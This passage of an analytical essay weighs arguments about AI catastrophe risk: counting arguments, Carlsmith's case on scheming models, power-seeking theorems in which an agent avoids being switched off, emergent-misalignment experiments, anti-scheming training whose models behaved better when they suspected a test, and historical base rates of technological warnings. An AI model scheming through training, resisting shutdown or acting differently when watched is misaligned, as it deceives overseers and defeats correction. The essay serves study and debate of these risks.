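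Applicants can still use the older, more prescriptive routes, Parts 50 and 52, instead of Part 53, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear power, welcomes the new rule in *Part 53* but argues that it still isn't fully risk-informed. The older rules may also change. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC issued Part 53 during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations under an executive order.

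## Reasoning from the range of possible AI systems

The analysts who studied reactors could weight each accident by how often valves, pumps and technicians fail. Nobody has records like that for an AI system powerful enough to escape human control. Some writers therefore reason from the outcome space alone:

1. A very capable AI system could have almost any goal.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals would turn out well for people if such a system pursued them.
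3. Developers cannot aim precisely enough to hit that share.
4. A bad outcome is therefore the default, and only very strong evidence about a particular system could overturn it.

This is a counting argument, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a version about whether a superintelligent AI would want to kill people. If the argument works, developers bear the burden of proof and must meet a very high standard of evidence. It is also the main support for the claim, which Shah rejected, that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without something like a proof.

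### Why a good goal might be rare

The premise that an AI could have almost any goal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). With some caveats, it holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom was replying to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. The thesis concerns only which goals are possible, but the counting argument also needs them to be close to equally likely, which the thesis does not imply.

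Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* defends the premise that few goals would turn out well. An AI with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might fill the future with a single excellent experience, replayed for ever. Another AI might value the feeling of making a discovery but not care whether anyone had discovered anything. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such omission could ruin the future, not that every omission would. If human values had 20 essential parts, and developers had an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, they would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

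Yudkowsky's examples assume that the AI shapes the whole future and that nobody can correct it. If people could still change the system, they would presumably notice the repetition and fix it. Developers might also aim for an AI that defers to people and so does not need a complete set of human values. Defenders of the argument reply that deference is also hard to achieve. That may be true, but the boredom example does not show it, because it is about an AI with incomplete values rather than one that defers to people.

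Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to current methods in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding good behaviour rather than by writing in a goal, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect AI systems to end up with strange preferences and, once powerful enough, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste of sugar but provide no energy.

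*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers analogies instead of a theory that could be tested against data. The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it can't show how often this would happen in AI training. Unlike evolution, AI developers can inspect the results and change the process.

### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

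*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the most careful version of the argument, applied to the narrower danger of "schemers", which are AIs that perform well in training because they want to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each training session. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as collecting gold coins in that session, or something that nearly always goes with it. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wanted them in the long run and realised that collecting coins now would help it survive training. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

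Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it. He compares it to predicting where a man called Bob went for dinner. The area might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, that ratio is little help in predicting his choice. Training might likewise favour non-schemers as a group. For example, a schemer has to work out when to behave well, and that extra effort could lower its score.

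He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which a system can end up as a schemer in many ways, so scheming should be taken seriously unless there is good reason to think training would prevent it. He admits that this is not especially principled. He gave a probability of about 25%, far from the default outcome but far too high to ignore, that a system would be a schemer if it pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and was trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

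### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals give a system reasons to do the same things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If the thesis is right, counting arguments are more worrying, because even an AI that only wanted to count blades of grass might not leave people alone. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of part of the thesis.

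For example, a robot can let someone switch it off, or it can go into a hall and then choose one of three rooms, where it stays.

```
Start --> Off
Start --> Hall --> Library
               --> Kitchen
               --> Garden room
```

There are 24 ways to assign the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end points, which are "Off" and three rooms. A room gets the top score in 18 of them, so a robot that always picks the highest-scoring end point avoids being off under 75% of the scorings. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would avoid being off under 99% of them.

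The proof pairs each scoring in which "Off" beats the library with one in which their two scores are exchanged, so that the library beats "Off". "Off" therefore cannot beat the library alone in a majority of scorings. Adding the kitchen and the garden room increases the share of scorings that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues generalised this to any environment with a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a score to each state, and their result compares all the ways of rearranging those scores among the states. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and has two choices, and the lasting outcomes it can reach through the first include a copy of those it can reach through the second. Then at least as many rearrangements favour the first choice as favour the second. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to stay alive, because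 dying leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes within reach.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they find the best result available under each of many reward functions and average those results. If each end point in the robot example gets a random score between 0 and 1, the average for "Off" is 1/2. In the hall, the robot can pick the best of three scores, which averages 3/4, so by this measure it has more power there.

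The result depends on giving every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others, because developers usually try to specify a good reward function. If the robot's developers want it to stop when told, they can give "Off" the top score, and it no longer matters that 18 of the 24 orders put another outcome first. Turner and colleagues also caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that the theorem does not prove that very capable AI systems will seek power.

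*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removes the assumption that the agent always finds the best option. It covers many kinds of decision-makers that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. This makes the result much more general, but it is still based on a count of settings and doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce.

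Turner later criticised this use of his work. In 2024 he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems because he had accepted that training creates systems that try to maximise reward. He argued that in practice the reward controls how strongly each training example changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the finished system will try to maximise it. He still worried that people would turn AI systems into autonomous agents and give them large projects.

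Two philosophers have also examined how much such results support the fear of catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow considered what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

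David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that leading theorems of this kind fall well short of supporting the conclusion people draw from them. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to seek enough power to permanently disempower everyone else. The robot in the example prefers the hall to being switched off, but the calculation gives no reason to think it would try to take over the building. Turner and colleagues had themselves written that they did not yet understand when one agent's power-seeking takes power away from others.

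These criticisms seem right about the step from the theorem to catastrophe. But the theorem still counters the view that an AI could resist shutdown only if someone had given it a human-like will to live, because the robot avoids being switched off under most scorings even though none of them includes a survival instinct.

### Why a count needs a measure

The robot example also shows how easily a count can change. Suppose there are seven places where someone could switch the robot off, and we treat each as a separate end point that the robot can choose. There are now ten end points, and "off" is best in 70% of the scorings instead of 25%. The building and the robot are much the same, and the share rose only because we described being off in more detail.

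This is a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule to give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. It uses a circle, a triangle with three equal sides whose corners lie on the circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means.

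| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick both ends at random on the circle | With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random distance from the centre | The chord must be less than half a radius away | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point in the circle as its midpoint | The midpoint must fall in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

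All three calculations are correct, but each applies to a different way of drawing chords. To choose between them, we need to know how someone will draw the chord. A counting argument about AI likewise needs a measure (a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the outcome space) that reflects how training works.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use such paradoxes to reject the principle of indifference altogether. They point out that coins and dice follow it only because people make them that way. If we treated every orientation of a die as equally likely, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners.

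A more moderate view, which Belrose and Pope attribute to the philosopher Michael Huemer, is to apply the principle only to the variables that explain the others. For example, if a machine cuts cubes by setting the length of their sides, it makes more sense to spread the probability evenly over lengths than over volumes. On this view, counting an AI's possible goals makes sense only if its goals explain its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think the behaviour explains the goals instead, because training produces many habits of behaviour and a "goal" is a convenient description of them.

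Belrose and Pope are right that a long list of possible goals need not mean a long list of behaviours. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. We could describe its goal as eating flies, snapping at small black dots, or any number of other things correlated with flies, but having more descriptions doesn't make the frog more likely to starve. However, descriptions that predict the same behaviour in the pond can predict different behaviour elsewhere. If someone released black plastic pellets, a frog that snaps at dots would fill its stomach with plastic. The argument is therefore less reassuring about an AI in situations very different from its training.

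### The comparison with networks that memorise

Belrose and Pope's best-known objection is that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything useful. A network "overfits" if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to succeed on new examples, because success requires following a fairly specific rule, while a network that overfits can give almost any answer. So by the same reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

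They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers trained the network on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Each answer could be any of 19,999 numbers, so about 10^430,096,561 possible tables of answers agree with all the training examples. If training picked one of these tables at random, the network would have about a one in 10⁴³ chance of getting even ten particular new sums right. The network nevertheless learned to add numbers it had never seen.

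Bad networks are possible, however. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%, while a normally trained network scored 98.5%. The bad networks' weights often differed only slightly from the good network's, but ordinary training did not find them.

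This is a strong objection to counting every possible behaviour equally. Defenders of the counting argument, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, reply that we should count settings of the network's weights instead. A simple rule needs fewer of the weights, so the rest can take any value, and many more settings produce that rule.

For example, suppose a tiny network stores its rule in 20 bits. A simple, correct rule needs 5 of them, which leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ or 32,768 settings produce it. Another 16,384 complicated rules need 15 bits each, so 32 settings produce each one. If these are the only candidates, the simple rule has about 6% of the settings. Suppose we then train the network on ten yes-or-no questions, and the complicated rules answer as if by tossing a coin. About 1 in 1,024 of them will get all ten right, which leaves 16 rules with 512 settings between them. The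 simple rule now has 98% of the remaining settings, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn it.

But if the complicated rules are schemers, they all answer the ten questions correctly, because that is how they survive training. The questions eliminate none of them, and the simple rule still has only 6%. This is the best reply to Belrose and Pope, because developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, but a capable schemer would pass such a test. Another reply is that researchers have learned over decades how to avoid overfitting but have no comparable experience with scheming.

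The reply's example assumes that a schemer needs only 15 bits, but a real one would have to understand its situation, plan far ahead and recognise when it was safe to stop pretending. If each schemer needed all 20 bits, only one setting would produce it, and the simple rule's share would rise to 67%. Hubinger's opponents also point out that nobody understands the weights of large networks well enough to carry out the count, and Turner says that Hubinger agrees. The improved argument avoids the false prediction about overfitting, but it no longer gives a numerical estimate.

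A video game experiment supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned an unintended goal that fitted the training perfectly, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem, even though many other unintended rules would still have fitted the data. Unlike a schemer, though, this AI could not understand that it was in training.

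### How strongly training must select

Let *g* be the share of possible systems that are good, and suppose training is *k* times as likely to produce any particular good system as any particular bad one. The chance of getting a good system is then

*gk* / (*gk* + 1 − *g*).

Suppose 1% of possible systems are good, and training is a thousand times more likely to produce any given good system than any given bad one. The good systems then have a combined weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the bad ones have a weight of 0.99. The chance of a good system is 10 ÷ 10.99, or about 91%. Good systems can therefore be rare among the possible systems and still be the likely result.

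| Share of systems that are good | No selection (*k* = 1) | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% |

Carlsmith makes a similar point with a much larger ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemers for every non-schemer. If each training step could halve that ratio, 100 steps would make the numbers equal. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

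But *k* measures only how strongly training favours good systems over bad ones. Training can be extremely effective at eliminating systems that perform badly without separating an honest system from a schemer with the same score, in which case *k* is 1 however long training lasts. It could even be less than 1 if human raters score flattering answers above honest ones, because training would then favour the flatterer. The dispute is therefore mostly about the strength and direction of selection, and counting possible systems cannot settle it.

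Winning that dispute would not show that an AI is safe either. A 91% chance of a good system leaves a 9% chance of a bad one, while the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe in the laboratory example was 1 in 800,000. If every bad system led to a catastrophe and 1% of the systems were good, *k* would have to be about 79 million to meet that limit. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is far below Carlsmith's 25%, but 0.1% is still 800 times the limit. Their figure would be low enough only if schemers rarely succeeded or the benefits of AI were much greater than in that example.

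### Experiments on what training produces

Researchers can study selection directly by training a system in a particular way and seeing how it behaves in other situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did so. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave such answers about 6% of the time.

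The researchers also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same kind of insecure code, but users had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Neither set made the models hostile in this way. The hostility seems to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not only on the code.

These results are evidence against the view that developers can train one behaviour without changing others, since nobody had rewarded the model for expressing a wish to enslave people. They are also evidence against the idea that training draws at random from all the systems that fit the examples. A random draw would produce arbitrary answers to unrelated questions, but these answers formed a recognisable pattern, as if training had taught the model to play a villain.

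In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and found that the models became harmful on other subjects too. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Becoming harmful in general fitted the training examples more efficiently than learning the narrow behaviour. This is rare direct evidence about the measure that counting arguments need, and it suggests that broad dispositions are easier to learn than narrow ones. That tendency is dangerous when some of the training examples are bad. It might also help developers if general helpfulness is just as easy to learn from good examples, but the experiment did not show that.

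Neither experiment tested whether training can remove deception. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tested this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. They measured how often the models took such "covert actions" in 26 kinds of test, many unlike the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. For o3, the odds of avoiding covert action rose about 37-fold.

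That figure resembles *k*, but it measures how often one model misbehaved, not how many possible models are schemers. It shows that training can greatly reduce deceptive behaviour, which the pessimistic version of the argument tends to leave out. However, the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that they behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. To find out how much, researchers would need tests that the models cannot distinguish from real work, or a reliable way to examine the models' reasoning.

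## The track record of new technologies and of warnings about them

Many people who doubt that AI will end in catastrophe argue from history rather than from the range of possible AI systems. They point out that people have feared new technologies before and humanity is still here. This argument mixes two base rates. One is how often a major technology has wiped out humanity, which is never. The other is how often warnings about technologies have been false. These rates can differ greatly, because if people mostly warn about dangerous technologies, most technologies could be harmless and most warnings still correct.

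### What a clean record implies

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. By his rule of succession, if an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Littlewood and Strigini's estimate for a developer with *n* successes in a row is the same rule applied to success. Like their model of machines, it starts by treating every underlying rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials without the event, each rate gets a weight of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the weighted average of *p* is

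∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2).

By this rule, if humanity has survived 100 major technologies, the chance that the next one will end humanity is 1/102, or about 1%. This is nearly 8,000 times the limit of 1 in 800,000 in the laboratory example. The chance of surviving another 100 is only about one half, as with Littlewood and Strigini's machines. So even someone who fully accepts the historical argument can't use the rule to show that the next technology is safe.

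An optimist can fairly object to the starting assumption. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the first technology will kill everyone, which is absurdly high for something like the plough. Suppose we instead start with a 50% chance that no technology could ever do this, and apply Laplace's rule to the remaining 50%. After 100 technologies without such a catastrophe, the chance that the next one kills everyone is about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 100 under Laplace's rule alone. Both calculations use the same record, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the starting assumptions.

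The number of technologies is also arbitrary. A historian who counted 1,000 inventions would get an estimate of about 0.1%. And the record is subject to observer selection, since nobody could look back on a technology that had killed everyone.

### Choosing the class

The larger difficulty is deciding which cases belong in the record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in 1866. Any person or thing belongs to many classes, and the event we care about may have a different frequency in each. AI is a machine, but it could also be a weapon, and some people think of it as more like a new species.

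| Class | Cases | Ended in extinction | Laplace's estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since farming began | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Weapons that might devastate civilisation (nuclear and biological) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Species more intelligent than the one before | 12 | 12 | 93% |

The first and last rows use rough counts by the blogger Scott Alexander, who offered them to show how easily people can pick a reference class that suits them. He calls this "reference class tennis". The middle row has so few cases that its 25% mostly reflects the rule's starting value of 50%.

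All three classes are open to challenge. No earlier invention could make plans, and weapons do nothing until someone uses them. Some of our ancestor species may have gradually evolved into their successors rather than being wiped out, and no ancestor species designed its successor or could inspect it beforehand.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That works for life insurance, where the insurer has records for smokers of a given age. It doesn't help much with AI more capable than people, because the narrowest class is empty and the wider ones give different base rates. To prefer one class, we need a reason to think its members share whatever causes the disaster. Weapons are the better comparison if AI is dangerous only when people misuse it, but the extinct species become more relevant if it might pursue goals of its own. So we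 can't choose a class without addressing the dispute about how AI works, which we had hoped to avoid by using a base rate.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks nobody can forecast well enough for arguments about AI and extinction to carry much weight. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow. Printing contributed to religious wars and later spread the works of Lenin and Hitler, but he would choose it again without hesitation. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario for AI as fairly unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusts long arguments about disaster, because it is easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how a society might adapt, so people who keep thinking about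 a danger become more pessimistic whether or not it is real.

Cowen adds that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that a country that refused AI would face the upheaval without the benefits, which might include protection from other existential risks. He expects China to shape the technology if Americans wait, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

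Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax.

Alexander tried to find a stronger version of Cowen's argument and considered three. The first relies on the low base rate of extinction, which leads to reference class tennis. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can lower that figure by splitting the harmless outcomes into more specific ones, and counting arguments about AI have the same flaw. The third is that a danger without proof counts as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between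 people, when nobody had yet studied the question. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

Alexander is right that ignorance alone is not reassuring. How much it should worry us depends on how often similar things fail. A passenger who knows nothing about an airliner can still expect to land safely, because airliners nearly always do. New programs usually fail, so a programmer who is unsure whether one works should expect that it doesn't.

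A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* also argued against Cowen that even if we can't foresee how a technology will change society over a century, that doesn't refute a technical argument about its immediate effects. An engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without predicting how cheap electricity will affect politics.

However, Alexander's three versions leave out Cowen's claim that there is no safe way to wait. That claim can be true even if AI is dangerous, provided that holding back would be at least as bad. This is the same kind of objection to delay as in the laboratory example, where waiting a year was no longer worthwhile once the example included another risk that the technology would reduce. To apply the claim to AI, Cowen would need at least a rough estimate of the dangers of going ahead and of holding back, and radical agnosticism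 rules that out.

### Drawing inventions from an urn

A clean record might also be due to luck. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

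Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so only nine states have such weapons. But physicists did not know this when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed even if governments had banned glass.

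Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes. States would have to become much better at preventing crimes or at solving global problems together, or far fewer people would have to want to cause destruction. By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

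A run of good draws from the urn does little to show that it contains no black balls. Suppose 1% of the balls are black and each draw is independent. The chance of drawing 100 balls without a black one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so such a record would not be surprising. The next 100 draws would have a 63% chance of including at least one black ball. If people keep drawing until the urn is empty, they will draw every black ball in it.

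In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that inventors do not draw at random. He observes that luck is hard to prove and that each technology develops through many steps that build on existing ones. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Finding one broken part among tens of thousands seems hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic with a rough picture of how the parts fit together does it every day. Ćirković admits that the map would be extremely complicated, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it is impossible.

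The mathematician John von Neumann was more pessimistic about this kind of selection. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the essay and argues that past gains no longer guarantee that faster science will be good for humanity. Selection also raises the problem that Szilard faced, because a detailed map of dangerous technologies could help someone build one.

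Ćirković is right that the urn is a crude model. Three years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb, Teller raised the possibility that one could ignite the air, so people can sometimes examine a technology's dangers before they build it. But Bostrom's argument depends only on people sometimes learning how dangerous a technology is too late to stop it, not on inventions being completely random.

Other critics worry about the remedies Bostrom discusses, such as surveillance of everyone, everywhere, to protect against some black balls. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reader defending Bostrom replied that he claims this would be necessary only if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. The reader also quoted Bostrom's view that the case for such measures is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. The urn model offers no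 way to estimate that probability.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Warnings are easier to count than catastrophic technologies, because regulators have received many warnings. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that only four were in fact false alarms. They were testing a claim critics of precaution often make, that acting before the evidence is conclusive leads to expensive rules against harmless things.

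*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, explains the method. The researchers searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. Most of the cases came from a few books that criticise regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. For that evidence, the researchers relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, and on their own reading of the literature where neither had reviewed the question.

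| Judgment | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

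The other three false alarms were a crop disease, irradiated food and swine flu. In 1976 a new flu virus infected a group of soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918, and experts believed a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease that affected about one vaccinated person in every 100,000 to 200,000.

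But acting on a warning can be the right decision even if the warning turns out to be false. At the higher of those rates, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases of the nerve disease. Six of the first 107 reported patients died, which suggests about 110 deaths. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine had prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, the programme would, on average, have prevented more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.7%. One adviser suggested a better option, making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread further, but officials feared that they could not then distribute it fast enough.

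Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against precaution, but their figures don't support so broad a claim. Their list contains only warnings that somebody had called false, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings in general are false. The list leaves out warnings that nearly everyone now accepts, which would lower the rate, and warnings that people have forgotten, which might raise it. The rate also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Of the 64 cases in which the risk was real, false or unsettled, 6% were false alarms if all the unsettled risks are real, and 56% were if none are.

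The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because someone has to show that a risk does not exist. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) adds that the researchers were too quick to call risks real. In his view, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes.

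In an article for Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about the definition. It wrongly said that the researchers considered the MMR question unsettled. They had reported that large studies found no link with autism, and excluded the case because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. But the group was right that an alarm can do harm without regulation, since many frightened parents did not vaccinate their children. An estimate of how often warnings are wrong should include such cases.

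The study does show that critics of regulation are unreliable judges of which alarms were false, since at least some of the alarms they called false, such as the one about damage to the ozone layer, were about serious dangers.

### Late lessons

Hansen and Tickner's chapter filled a gap in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which had no cases of unnecessary precaution. Its 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos and mad cow disease, were all missed dangers. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but found none they considered suitable. For each hazard, experts traced the first warnings and what people did about them. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency told the experts to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight.

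The toxicologist Robert Maynard found the book useful but thought this search was odd, because if regulators ban something, nobody may ever learn whether it would have done harm. For instance, companies might reject many safe drugs after a worrying early test, and those drugs never enter the record. Maynard wrote in *Late lessons from early warnings* that regulators may often get things wrong, but "we have no way of knowing how often they 'get things right'". He also noted that the book offers no method for judging how strong the evidence of harm must be, or for weighing it against the cost of acting.

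The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has chapters on lead in petrol, mercury poisoning and other hazards. According to its introduction, the editors chose the topics with the help of scientific advisers, and the chapter authors had already studied their cases extensively. The histories are therefore well informed, but they don't measure how often warnings are right. As with the search for near misses before industrial explosions, looking back from known disasters will nearly always turn up a warning. A fairer test would follow a random sample of all the warnings made in a given year, including forgotten ones.

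Warnings about asbestos and lead were available for decades before governments acted effectively. Delay has therefore done great harm in some cases, though nobody knows how common such cases are.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed an experiment that would have created such bacteria after colleagues objected.

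In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They admitted that the dangers were only potential. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required it.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause on experiments with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Riskier ones would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed rules in 1976.

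Researchers then tested the feared hazard. In Britain, volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survived in their guts for only a few days. In the United States, NIH scientists worked in a high-security laboratory with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. They put its DNA into bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Some forms of the recombined DNA could infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics replied that these tests covered only one virus and one weak strain of bacteria. Still, the tests addressed the mechanism that had caused the alarm, and the virus they used would have made an infection easy to detect.

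The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Diabetics were using human insulin from modified bacteria by 1982.

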